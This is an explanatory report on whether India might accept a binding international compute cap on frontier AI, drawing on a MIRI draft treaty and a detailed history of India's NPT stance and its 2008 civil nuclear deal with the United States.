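# Conditions under which India might accept binding international limits on frontier AI

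## What would a binding limit on frontier AI be, and why does India's nuclear history bear on it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, and more recently some political leaders, have argued that states should limit their development by treaty. They fear that people could use such models to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that people might lose control of the models. A binding limit, unlike a voluntary declaration, is a treaty obligation that forbids or caps some AI development and provides a way to check compliance. As of late November 2026, no such limit is in force.

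India refused for decades to join the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and tested nuclear weapons outside it. In 2005–2008, it accepted inspections on part of its nuclear programme in return for access to civil nuclear trade. An Indian government would probably also expect something in return before signing a treaty on frontier AI, perhaps computing power, a say over the rules or special status.

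### Compute and how to count it

Developers train a model by having computers work through very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The processing power this takes is called compute, and most of it comes from specialised chips (GPUs). A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation. Multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds gives an estimate of the size of a training run. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia often used as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ (a one followed by fifteen zeros) operations a second. Sixteen of them working at that rate for a week perform roughly 10²² FLOP.

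*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals for an AI treaty made since 2023 and found that most start from this number. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Chips are also physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can find, count and withhold them. But compute is a rough proxy for danger. Its link to capability is an observed pattern that could weaken, and researchers disagree about whether to count compute used on a model after its initial training.

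### Forms a limit could take

The simplest binding limit is a cap on training compute, which would bar anyone from training a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals whose restrictions begin anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). Sixteen H100s would pass the lower threshold in less than a day, so a cap there would affect university laboratories, while a cap at the higher threshold would affect only the larger developers. Some proposals add a further threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models.

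Under licensing, a regulator decides case by case. Scholefield and colleagues recommend something close to this. Above a compute threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would audit a developer's models, security and management, and could order a pause. The weakness is that nobody yet knows how to write evaluations that reliably show a model to be safe, and the British institute has conceded that its own cannot serve as certificates. Much would therefore depend on the auditors' judgement, so every country has a reason to care who they are.

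Governments would register chips and inspect data centres to check that others respect a cap or the terms of a licence, but neither measure is itself a limit. The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

States have so far agreed on much less. Most international initiatives are voluntary commitments or broad principles. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP identifies models that pose "systemic risk" and does not ban any model for its size. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority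 the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than frontier AI, for more than a decade. Even so, a UN conference on them in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules, and the delegates gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But more than thirty political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. A commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, lists India first among the middle powers that could press AI companies into common safety standards.

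### A full draft: the agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example of a binding limit because it sets out specific text that a government would sign, with commentary on each article. It is a strict proposal from one end of the debate, published in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until someone knows how to build it safely. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

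Under Article IV, no party may carry out or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Models that existed before the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Runs up to 10²² FLOP need no permission, but anyone planning a larger one must report it in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

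These are low numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. On their assumptions about chip speed, about 130 H100s would reach the cap in three months. Those chips would cost around $4 million at their 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen. A cap at that level would bind ordinary technology companies and national research programmes as well as the few frontier firms.

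They defend the low figure on the grounds that algorithms improve. The number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year, so in three more years at that pace, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵. Article VIII restricts research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them for the same reason.

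Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100 chips must be in a facility that its government has declared. Each party has 120 days to find such clusters, move them and file a register of their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. The threshold of sixteen follows from the training limits. At realistic speeds, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the cap with a cluster below the registration threshold would be impractical.

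An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, runs the agreement. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The Council may invite other parties to sit in on discussions and may add members. Any party can suggest an amendment, but the Council may ignore it. Amendments that the Council itself proposes take effect once its members agree.

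**Inspection.** Declared facilities would be under continuous on-site verification. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices in the chips that let the Council switch the chips off. Militaries and intelligence agencies could negotiate limits on physical access to sensitive sites. If a hidden site is suspected, the host must open it to a challenge inspection within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. Each challenge inspection requires consensus in the Council, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own territory. India, as an ordinary party, could object to particular inspectors but could not block the inspection.

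If a country outside the agreement asks to buy AI chips or chip-making equipment, the default is refusal, and it needs authorisation even for ordinary advanced chips. It could still rent monitored computing power from a party's data centres, though Scher and colleagues note that the parties could block that too. Article XII allows a party, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in any country, member or not, where credible evidence points to an attempt to build superintelligence. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be making such an attempt. A country that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable all its registered clusters before it leaves.

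The same limits could be governed in other ways. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, keeps the 10²⁴ cap and the sixteen-chip rule but gives every party a vote in an annual conference. Its executive council has ten members elected by region and five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority of the council can order an inspection, and no single member can veto it.

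### The 1967 line and "nuclear apartheid"

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so the class had closed before anyone could sign. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They agreed not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. All other parties agreed never to make or acquire them, and to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards (inspections and accounting) on the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no date. No amendment can pass without the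 votes of all the nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty.

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, two years after it defeated India in a border war. The test forced Indians to debate publicly for the first time whether to build their own bomb, according to a history published by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Some demanded one, and many recoiled from the idea. In 1965 India called for a non-proliferation treaty that would not discriminate between states, but in 1968 it declined to sign the treaty that emerged. India exploded its first device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's Article IX cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. On 11 and 13 May 1998 it carried out five more tests and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state.

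Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, gave the best-known statement of India's case a few months later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He wrote that India would have preferred a world without nuclear weapons, but could not accept a treaty under which five countries relied on them for their own security while telling everyone else they were dangerous. The NPT originally had a 25-year term, and Singh argued that the parties made this inequality permanent when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He added that alliances or partnerships with nuclear powers protected most other countries, leaving only Africa and southern Asia outside. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". In general terms, the objection is that the treaty preserved the advantage of those who had arrived first.

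Not everyone in the region accepted this explanation for India's tests. A critic in the South Asian magazine *Himal* argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, and dismissed the talk of fighting apartheid as an excuse for the bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traces the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that security required nuclear weapons, and to a widespread public thirst for international recognition. India's motive matters for AI because a government that objects to unequal rules as such will hold out for equal ones, whereas a government that mainly resents its own place in the ranking may settle for a better place.

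### Why a cap on frontier AI could draw the same objection

The difficulty is clear from comparing the two texts, even if no Indian official has read the MIRI draft. Under the draft, companies that have already trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP may keep and run them, but nobody else may train an equivalent. Article XIII adds that parties gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A party that wants to import chip-making equipment also needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so a country without an advanced chip industry at the start could acquire one only with their permission.

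The objection would still apply even though India has little at the frontier to lose. India had no bomb in 1968 either, but it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it wanted to keep the option of building one. Singh writes that after China's nuclear test, no responsible Indian leader could have ruled out that option.

Some differences between the draft and the NPT favour the draft. Its cap applies to every country, including the United States and China, whereas the NPT let five countries keep their arsenals with no deadline for giving them up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Developers have also released many of the existing large models for anyone to download, so part of the head start is already shared. And according to deterrence theory, a nuclear weapon protects the state that holds it, while a superintelligence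 of the kind MIRI fears would destroy its owner along with everyone else. An Indian government that shared this fear would see little privilege in being allowed to build one. But the cap is set far below superintelligence, at models with ordinary commercial and military uses, where a head start is valuable.

The draft's rule-making is less equal than the NPT's. An amendment to the NPT binds only the parties that ratify it, whereas the draft's Executive Council could change India's obligations without India's agreement. A party may leave the NPT by giving three months' notice and a statement of reasons, with no duty to dismantle anything first. The sister draft would give India a vote, but it reserves permanent seats for the same five countries that the NPT recognises, a group Singh describes as a "self-identified and closed club". Countries outside the agreement would fare worst, since they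 would face a chip embargo and possible attack under terms they had never accepted. The MIRI commentary on Article I cites India, along with Pakistan and Israel, as a country that acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, to explain why an AI agreement must be stricter.

Scher and colleagues expect states with substantial economic and military resources to join only if membership suits their interests, and they leave open which states will negotiate a seat on the Council beside the first two. India likewise negotiated its way out of the choice that the NPT had offered it. The 2008 deal worked around the treaty's 1967 cutoff date, which remains in Article IX.

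## What did India give and get in the 2008 civil nuclear deal?

The 2008 deal opened most of India's power reactors to permanent inspection and ended a ban on selling India reactors and fuel. It did not cap India's nuclear weapons. The deal consists of six documents drawn up between July 2005 and October 2008. India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA and its trade agreement with the United States, known as the 123 Agreement, place legal duties on both sides. The other four documents are a political statement, an Indian plan, an American law and a decision by the countries that export nuclear technology.

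The ban went back to India's first nuclear test in 1974. Exporting countries responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets rules for nuclear sales by consensus. By 2005 those rules let members sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Ramachandran, writing for the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA) in New Delhi, explained that the NPT defines India as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons. India would therefore have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors before NSG members could sell it a reactor.

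### Recognition without NPT status

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh publicly outlined a bargain in Washington on 18 July 2005. According to the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush told Singh that India, "as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", should acquire the same benefits as other such states. He said he would ask Congress to change American law, work with allies to change the international rules, and consult partners about admitting India to ITER, an international fusion project, and to a forum on new reactor designs.

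Singh made more commitments. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and voluntarily place them under safeguards. It would sign an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. It would continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and work with Washington towards a treaty to end the production of material for bombs. It would not export enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce such material, to countries that lacked it, and it would align its export controls with those of the NSG and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

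The phrase Bush used has no legal definition. It would fit Japan or Germany, which have advanced nuclear industries and no bombs. The two leaders did not apply the NPT's term, "nuclear-weapon state", to India. They did acknowledge that India had military nuclear facilities, since Singh promised to separate them from civilian ones. An Indian commentary, IDSA's *Good Day for India?*, described the result as tacit admission to the global nuclear fold.

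The later documents use similar wording. The preamble to the safeguards agreement calls India "a State with advanced nuclear technology", and the 123 Agreement describes both parties in similar terms. India gained this respectful description and much of the trade open to recognised nuclear-weapon states, but its legal position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not change.

### Tarapur and the fear of another cut-off

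The joint statement names one fuel supply, for the reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. An American company built them in the 1960s, and the United States agreed in 1963 to supply their enriched uranium for thirty years. After India's 1974 test, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required buyers of American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused, and American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s, about a decade before the agreement was due to expire. India then had to rely on a series of other suppliers.

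India's obligations continued after a supplier changed its own law and ended deliveries. Inspections went on, and in 2006 the Indian government still listed both Tarapur reactors among the four under safeguards.

India asked for fuel from several countries, a stockpile, and an agreed procedure for restoring supplies. Each guarantee it obtained would soften another cut-off like the one at Tarapur. This strongly suggests that Tarapur was the reason for the guarantees, although this is not stated in any of the documents of 2005–2008.

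### The separation plan

Singh first had to say which facilities were civilian. His government presented its initial plan, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), to Parliament on 7 March 2006. On 11 May, he presented a version that named the reactors. The Indian strategic analyst Brahma Chellaney later posted that version on his website as *India’s final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2007).

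The Indian government argued that separating civilian from military nuclear facilities was unusually hard for India because its weapons work had grown out of nuclear power research and the two remained mixed together, whereas other nuclear-armed states had begun with dedicated military programmes. The main test for each facility was whether inspection would harm national security. The government would also exclude a civilian facility from inspection if it stood inside a larger site of strategic importance. It called these decisions "solely an Indian determination", and neither Washington nor the IAEA had a formal say in them.

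India agreed to offer 14 of the 22 power reactors it had in operation or under construction for safeguards between 2006 and 2014. The schedule began in 2006 with two reactors each at Tarapur, Rajasthan and Kudankulam. Four more in Rajasthan would follow between 2007 and 2010, two at Kakrapar in 2012 and two at Narora in 2014.

India's concession was smaller than the figure of 14 reactors suggests. Dawn's *US-India nuclear accord* reported at the time that six of the 14 were already under IAEA safeguards, including the two still being built at Kudankulam. The new offer was therefore eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each. Their total of 1,760 megawatts was about 26 per cent of the 6,730 megawatts that Dawn gave for all 22 reactors once complete. The government emphasised that the share of capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 per cent by 2014, but much of that rise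 would come from Kudankulam, whose Russian reactors are far larger than the Indian ones.

India kept eight reactors closed to inspectors. It may run them for electricity, but nothing in the plan prevents it from extracting plutonium for weapons from their spent fuel.

The Indian government refused safeguards on its fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. India had a small test breeder at Kalpakkam and was building a 500-megawatt prototype beside it, as the second stage of a long-term programme that would eventually run on thorium. The government said the technology was still at the research stage. A breeder outside safeguards can also supply plutonium for weapons, but the plan does not mention this use.

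**Other facilities.** India agreed to shut down the CIRUS research reactor in 2010 and to move the French-supplied core of another research reactor, APSARA, out of its main nuclear research centre so that inspectors could have access to it. It offered for inspection six units of the Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad, two storage sites for spent fuel, and the Tarapur reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors would cover the Tarapur plant only during particular runs. India also declared nine research institutes and three heavy-water plants civilian but considered safeguards irrelevant to them. It kept its enrichment plant, its other reprocessing plants and its military reactors outside safeguards.

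India promised to place all future civilian power reactors under safeguards, including breeders, but kept the sole right to decide which reactors were civilian. Imported reactors would have to be civilian, because suppliers would sell only to safeguarded facilities, so India had a real choice only over the reactors it would build itself.

### Fuel in return for permanent safeguards

The plan's penultimate paragraph ties the inspections to fuel. The United States undertook to work for conditions in which India could buy fuel reliably from companies in several countries. It then offered four further steps:

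- to write assurances about fuel into its bilateral agreement with India;
- to join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA;
- to support an Indian effort to build a strategic reserve against any disruption over the lifetime of its reactors;
- if supplies failed anyway, to convene with India a group of friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, and pursue ways to restore them.

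India would negotiate a safeguards agreement "in light of" these understandings, and the agreement would also allow it to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. Taking that into account, India would place its civilian facilities under safeguards in perpetuity. This permanent commitment thus came last, in return for the assurances.

Washington had promised to seek, support and convene, but it had not guaranteed any delivery of fuel. It could keep its promises in good faith while India's reactors ran short. In 2006, most of the promises also depended on others. Congress had to change the law, the NSG had to change its rules, and private companies in several countries had to be willing to sell.

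### The Hyde Act

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the United States to have a formal agreement with any country to which it exports reactors or fuel. A non-nuclear-weapon state must also accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In December 2006 Congress passed an exception for India, the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act*. The House approved the final text by 330 votes to 59, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*, and the Senate agreed without a recorded vote.

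The Act placed no legal duty on India. It allowed the president to waive the usual requirements once he determined that seven conditions held. India had to have a credible separation plan and to have finished every legal step required before signing a permanent safeguards agreement. It had to be making substantial progress on an Additional Protocol and working for a treaty to end the production of bomb material. It had to support efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and to take steps to secure its nuclear exports. The NSG also had to have agreed by consensus to permit the trade.

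Congress also withheld part of the "full" cooperation described in the joint statement. American agencies could license exports for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production only to a multinational facility or a programme for a fuel cycle less useful for weapons. American exports would end if an Indian company or citizen made a significant transfer of nuclear or missile technology that violated international guidelines, although the president could make exceptions.

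The president must report to Congress every year on India's compliance and on whether imported uranium has affected the rate at which India makes bombs. The concern is that foreign fuel for civilian reactors leaves more of India's own uranium free for military ones, even if none of the imported uranium enters a weapon. The report must also assess India's support for American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, a subject the July 2005 statement had not mentioned.

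Some of the Act's policy statements were in tension with the fuel promises of 2006. Under the Act, the United States was to keep any Indian fuel reserve to "reasonable reactor operating requirements", while the 2006 plan described a reserve for the lifetime of the reactors. If American exports to India stopped under American law, the United States was also to try to stop other countries' exports, although the plan had committed it to bring friendly countries together to restore supply. The United States could follow both policies if a mine flooded or a company failed, but not if it had ended the trade itself, as it did at Tarapur.

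Bush (2006), in *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde ... Act*, said that approving the act did not mean he adopted these statements of policy. That helped India while he was in office, but the passages remained in the law, and a later president could follow them.

### The safeguards agreement and "corrective measures"

The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. A week earlier, the agency had circulated India's separation plan to its members after questions about what the inspections would cover, according to *India files nuclear separation plan with IAEA* (Varadarajan, 2008). The agreement's text is in *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA, 2009).

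India committed not to use anything covered by the agreement for weapons or any other military purpose, and the IAEA committed to verify this. India must keep accounts of its nuclear material, report on it regularly and admit inspectors. For reactors, the maximum number of routine inspections rises with the amount of material, up to twelve a year, and above a set amount the agency has the right to access them at any time. Inspectors may examine sensitive design information in India, without taking it away.

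IAEA safeguards cover the facilities that India chooses to list. The annex of facilities was blank when the parties signed, and India adds a site by notifying the agency "on the basis of its sole determination". Safeguards also apply to imported fuel, and to any plutonium that India makes from it, wherever they go in India, so an unlisted plant is subject to inspection while it holds them. But this agreement gives the IAEA no right to search for undeclared activity at a purely military site, so it has no equivalent of the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft.

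India cannot withdraw a facility on its own once it has listed it. Safeguards end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that the facility is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. The agreement has no clause for unilateral withdrawal and lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both parties agree to terminate it. If India broke the agreement, the IAEA's board could demand a remedy and then take the measures that the agency's statute allows.

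India secured language in the preamble to its safeguards agreement that makes access to the international fuel market, with support for a strategic fuel reserve, "an essential basis" of its consent to safeguards. The preamble also notes that India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel stops. The agreement does not define these measures.

A narrow reading of the preamble fits the text better than a broad one. On the narrow reading, India could draw on its reserve, find other suppliers, or put its own uranium into the reactors and accept safeguards on it. On the broad reading, India could take a reactor out of safeguards and run it on its own unsafeguarded fuel, which would give it real leverage over its suppliers. But the numbered clauses on termination do not allow this, and lawyers normally use a preamble to interpret a treaty's clauses rather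 than to override them. The Hyde Act also made permanent safeguards a condition of the trade. The preamble's wording let an Indian government tell its Parliament that it had a remedy, while the IAEA's other members could point to the clauses on permanence.

### The suppliers' waiver

After American law changed, the NSG's rules still blocked the deal, and any one member could have vetoed an exception. A first meeting ended on 22 August 2008 without agreement, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). The members met again in Vienna from 4 to 6 September to discuss an American draft and adopted it by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records. In its statement on the decision, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom accused Washington of strong-arming six governments that had opposed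 the exemption, which it argued violated the NPT.

In its 2008 waiver, the Nuclear Suppliers Group noted steps that India had taken "voluntarily". These were largely what India had promised in July 2005: to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and maintain strict export controls. The group then exempted India from the rule that a buyer must have safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Members may now sell India items on the group's control list for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian facilities.

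The waiver does not oblige any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to sell to India. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported that members carry it out "without prejudice to national positions". They also inform one another of approved transfers. The waiver is plainly a status exemption, since it names only India and sets no criteria by which Pakistan or Israel could qualify. It let India buy from the group's members without becoming one, and India's later bid to join failed.

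The order of events protected India. The Hyde Act required India to complete the legal steps that come before signing the safeguards agreement, but not to sign it, so India could wait until the ban was lifted. It signed in February 2009, five months after the waiver, and the agreement took effect in May. The agreement required India to file its list of facilities only after India itself had determined that the necessary conditions were in place. Rediff's *India notifies separation plan to IAEA* (2009) reported that India filed the list that October. Its new suppliers were already free to trade by then.

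### The 123 Agreement

The last document is named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Negotiators finished the text in the summer of 2007, and the U.S. Department of State published it as *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007). The two governments signed the agreement on 10 October 2008, and it entered into force on 6 December, according to their later *Arrangements and Procedures*. It runs for 40 years, with extensions of ten years each.

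Each government must facilitate nuclear trade and may not use licences to restrict it. If a licence takes more than four months, the other side can call for urgent consultations within 30 days. India may import low-enriched uranium for the lifetime of its reactors, but transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology would require an amendment. India may not use these imports, or anything it makes with them, for military purposes. Under Article 2.4, the agreement does not affect anything else, including "military nuclear facilities" that either country developed independently.

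India also won consent in principle to reprocess American-supplied fuel. It first had to build a new plant for the purpose, to be run under IAEA safeguards, and the two governments had to agree on procedures within a year of starting talks. India wanted this because its breeder programme runs on plutonium from spent fuel.

Article 5.6 repeats the fuel assurances from India's own 2006 plan almost word for word. As a result, the binding agreement oddly states that the United States is "willing to incorporate assurances regarding fuel supply" in that same agreement. The article also includes the strategic reserve and the group of friendly suppliers, but the United States still promises support and consultation on these. India had moved the promises into a text that both governments signed, but they still did not guarantee delivery.

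Indian critics doubted even that much. Under Article 2.1, each side carries out the agreement in accordance with its national laws. A commentary on Chellaney's website, *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* (2007), argues that this gives the Hyde Act priority over the agreement. It contrasts the text with the 1985 American agreement with China, which upheld the principle that a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Article 16.4 offers a counterargument, since it requires both sides to act in good faith and in accordance with international law. But the critics' case grew stronger when Congress approved the agreement. According to the *Official text of U.S. legislation ratifying civil nuclear deal with India* (2008), Congress made it expressly subject to the Hyde Act. An American exporter also needs a licence from an American agency, which cannot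 issue one in breach of American law, whatever international law requires.

### What would follow an Indian nuclear test

None of the six documents forbids India from testing nuclear weapons. The moratorium in the joint statement is unilateral, so a later Indian government could lift it, and the 123 Agreement does not mention testing. The bans on military use in that agreement and in the safeguards agreement cover only listed facilities, imported items and what India makes with them. A test using material from the military programme would therefore breach neither agreement. The penalties for a test would come from American law and suppliers' decisions.

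Under section 106 of the Hyde Act, the waivers lapse if the president determines that India has exploded a nuclear device since the Act became law. The ordinary rules would apply again, including the condition that India accept safeguards on all its facilities. A separate section of the Atomic Energy Act ends nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device, unless the president waives the cutoff on security grounds. Congress had excused India under that section for acts before 18 July 2005, which covers its 1974 and 1998 tests but not any new one.

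The 123 Agreement allows the same outcome through a slower process of notice and consultation. Either government may terminate the agreement by giving a year's notice and its reasons. After consultations, it may stop cooperating before the year ends if it decides that the two sides cannot resolve the matter. Both must consider whether the other acted because of a changed security environment or in response to similar actions by other states. If India tested after China or Pakistan had, it could cite this wording in its defense, but the United States could still terminate the agreement.

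Washington could also demand the return of the equipment and fuel it had supplied, and of any plutonium produced from them. It would first have to consult India, give special weight to keeping the reactors running, and pay fair market value and the costs of removal. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), a commentary also on Chellaney's website, notes that Washington had kept the right to suspend all cooperation after a test, including consent to reprocessing. It treats the accompanying political assurances as worth little beside that legal right.

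Russia, France and other suppliers would decide for themselves whether to keep supplying India after a test. The waiver contains no automatic penalty for testing, although the NSG's general guidelines provide for members to consult after a nuclear explosion and consider ending transfers. The Hyde Act and the fuel assurances would then conflict in practice, because India could ask Washington to convene the friendly suppliers, while US policy under the Act would be to persuade those same countries to stop.

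The inspections would continue, because Article 16.3 keeps some provisions of the 123 Agreement in force after its termination. These cover peaceful use, IAEA safeguards and Article 5.6(c), which contains India's promise of permanent safeguards and the phrase about corrective measures. Article 16.3 omits Articles 5.6(a) and (b), which contain the American promises on fuel. Article 14.8 adds that the rules on ending cooperation are not meant to weaken either side's rights under Article 5.6, so India could argue that the fuel assurances still applied. On the plainest reading, though, a test could leave India with permanent inspections and no American fuel, as happened at Tarapur. India would then have to rely on the other suppliers and whatever fuel reserve it had built.

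### The terms of the exchange

| What India gave | What it got | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent safeguards on 14 of 22 power reactors, eight of them newly offered | Permission for NSG members to sell it reactors and fuel for safeguarded civilian facilities | Eight power reactors, two fast breeders and its military sites outside safeguards |
| A promise to place all future civilian reactors under safeguards | American promises to help secure fuel from several countries, support a reserve and try to restore failed supplies | The sole right to decide which future reactors are civilian |
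| A commitment not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology, and tighter export controls | American consent in principle to reprocess supplied fuel in a new safeguarded plant | Its own enrichment plant and most of its reprocessing outside safeguards |
| Continuation of its voluntary moratorium on tests | A trade agreement with no clause against testing, and compensation if Washington took back its supplies | The legal freedom to test, at the risk of losing the trade |
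| Support for negotiating a treaty to end production of bomb material | Recognition as a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", without nuclear-weapon-state status under the NPT | A weapons programme with no agreed ceiling, outside the NPT |

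## Why did India accept the deal, and what did each side receive?

India could have bought foreign uranium well before 2008 if it had opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors. It refused, even when its own reactors ran short of fuel. The shortage helps explain why Manmohan Singh's government wanted a deal, but not why it insisted on keeping the weapons programme closed to inspectors. The government also resented what exclusion from nuclear trade implied about India's status. The US administration saw a strong India as a counterweight to China and was willing to get the trade rules changed.

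### The uranium shortage

Most Indian reactors are heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium. In 2002–03 these reactors generated 80 per cent of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year, but in 2007–08 they generated only 50 per cent. India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, blamed a lack of fuel (*Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors*, 2008). New reactors had raised the heavy-water fleet's capacity from 2,400 to 3,580 megawatts in five years, yet the fleet produced less electricity in 2006–07 than in 2002–03.

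India had largely caused the shortage itself. According to Frontline's *Fuel crisis*, a committee of its atomic energy department warned in August 2000 that uranium might run short from 2003–04, but the department still sought approval for four more reactors. The auditors found long delays in opening mines at three of the better deposits. The mills were also too small for the existing mines, so about 93,000 tonnes of ore were waiting to be milled in March 2007. The auditors judged that India had enough uranium to run 10,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors for 40 years, but this was true only if ore too poor to mine at a profit was included. The reactors would need about 101,600 tonnes, and the auditors classed only 71,159 tonnes as economically viable.

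The auditors estimated that a new uranium mine takes ten to fifteen years from first exploration to production, and imports could arrive much sooner. India Environment Portal's *SOS on uranium fuel supply* reports that Shreyans Kumar Jain, then head of the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India, publicly urged the government to conclude the American deal because his reactors were running at 48 per cent.

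Capacity factors recovered after the deal. The 2008 and 2009 figures in the table below come from *Non-Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (Lok Sabha, 2009), a government answer to the lower house of parliament. The later figures come from *Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL)* (Committee on Public Undertakings, 2025), a parliamentary inquiry.

| Period | Capacity factor | Reactors counted |
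|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 80% | Heavy-water reactors |
| 2007–08 | 50% | Heavy-water reactors |
| 2008–09 | about 50% | All |
| April–November 2009 | about 60% | All |
| 2020–21 | 80.8% | All |
| 2024–25 | 86.6% | All |

According to the 2009 answer, three reactors on imported uranium ran at 83 to 99 per cent between April and November, while eleven on Indian uranium ran at 43 to 65 per cent. In a later answer to the Lok Sabha, the government credited the recovery to both imports and new Indian mines and mills, which supplied the reactors outside safeguards.

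### The weapons programme, recognition and China

Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told the *Indian Express* in February 2006 that India could not put its fast breeder reactors on the civilian list because it needed them for both long-term energy and its nuclear deterrent. The separation plan that Singh presented a month later left them off that list. Kakodkar's remark is unusually direct evidence of a military motive, since the plan gave only research as the reason for excluding them.

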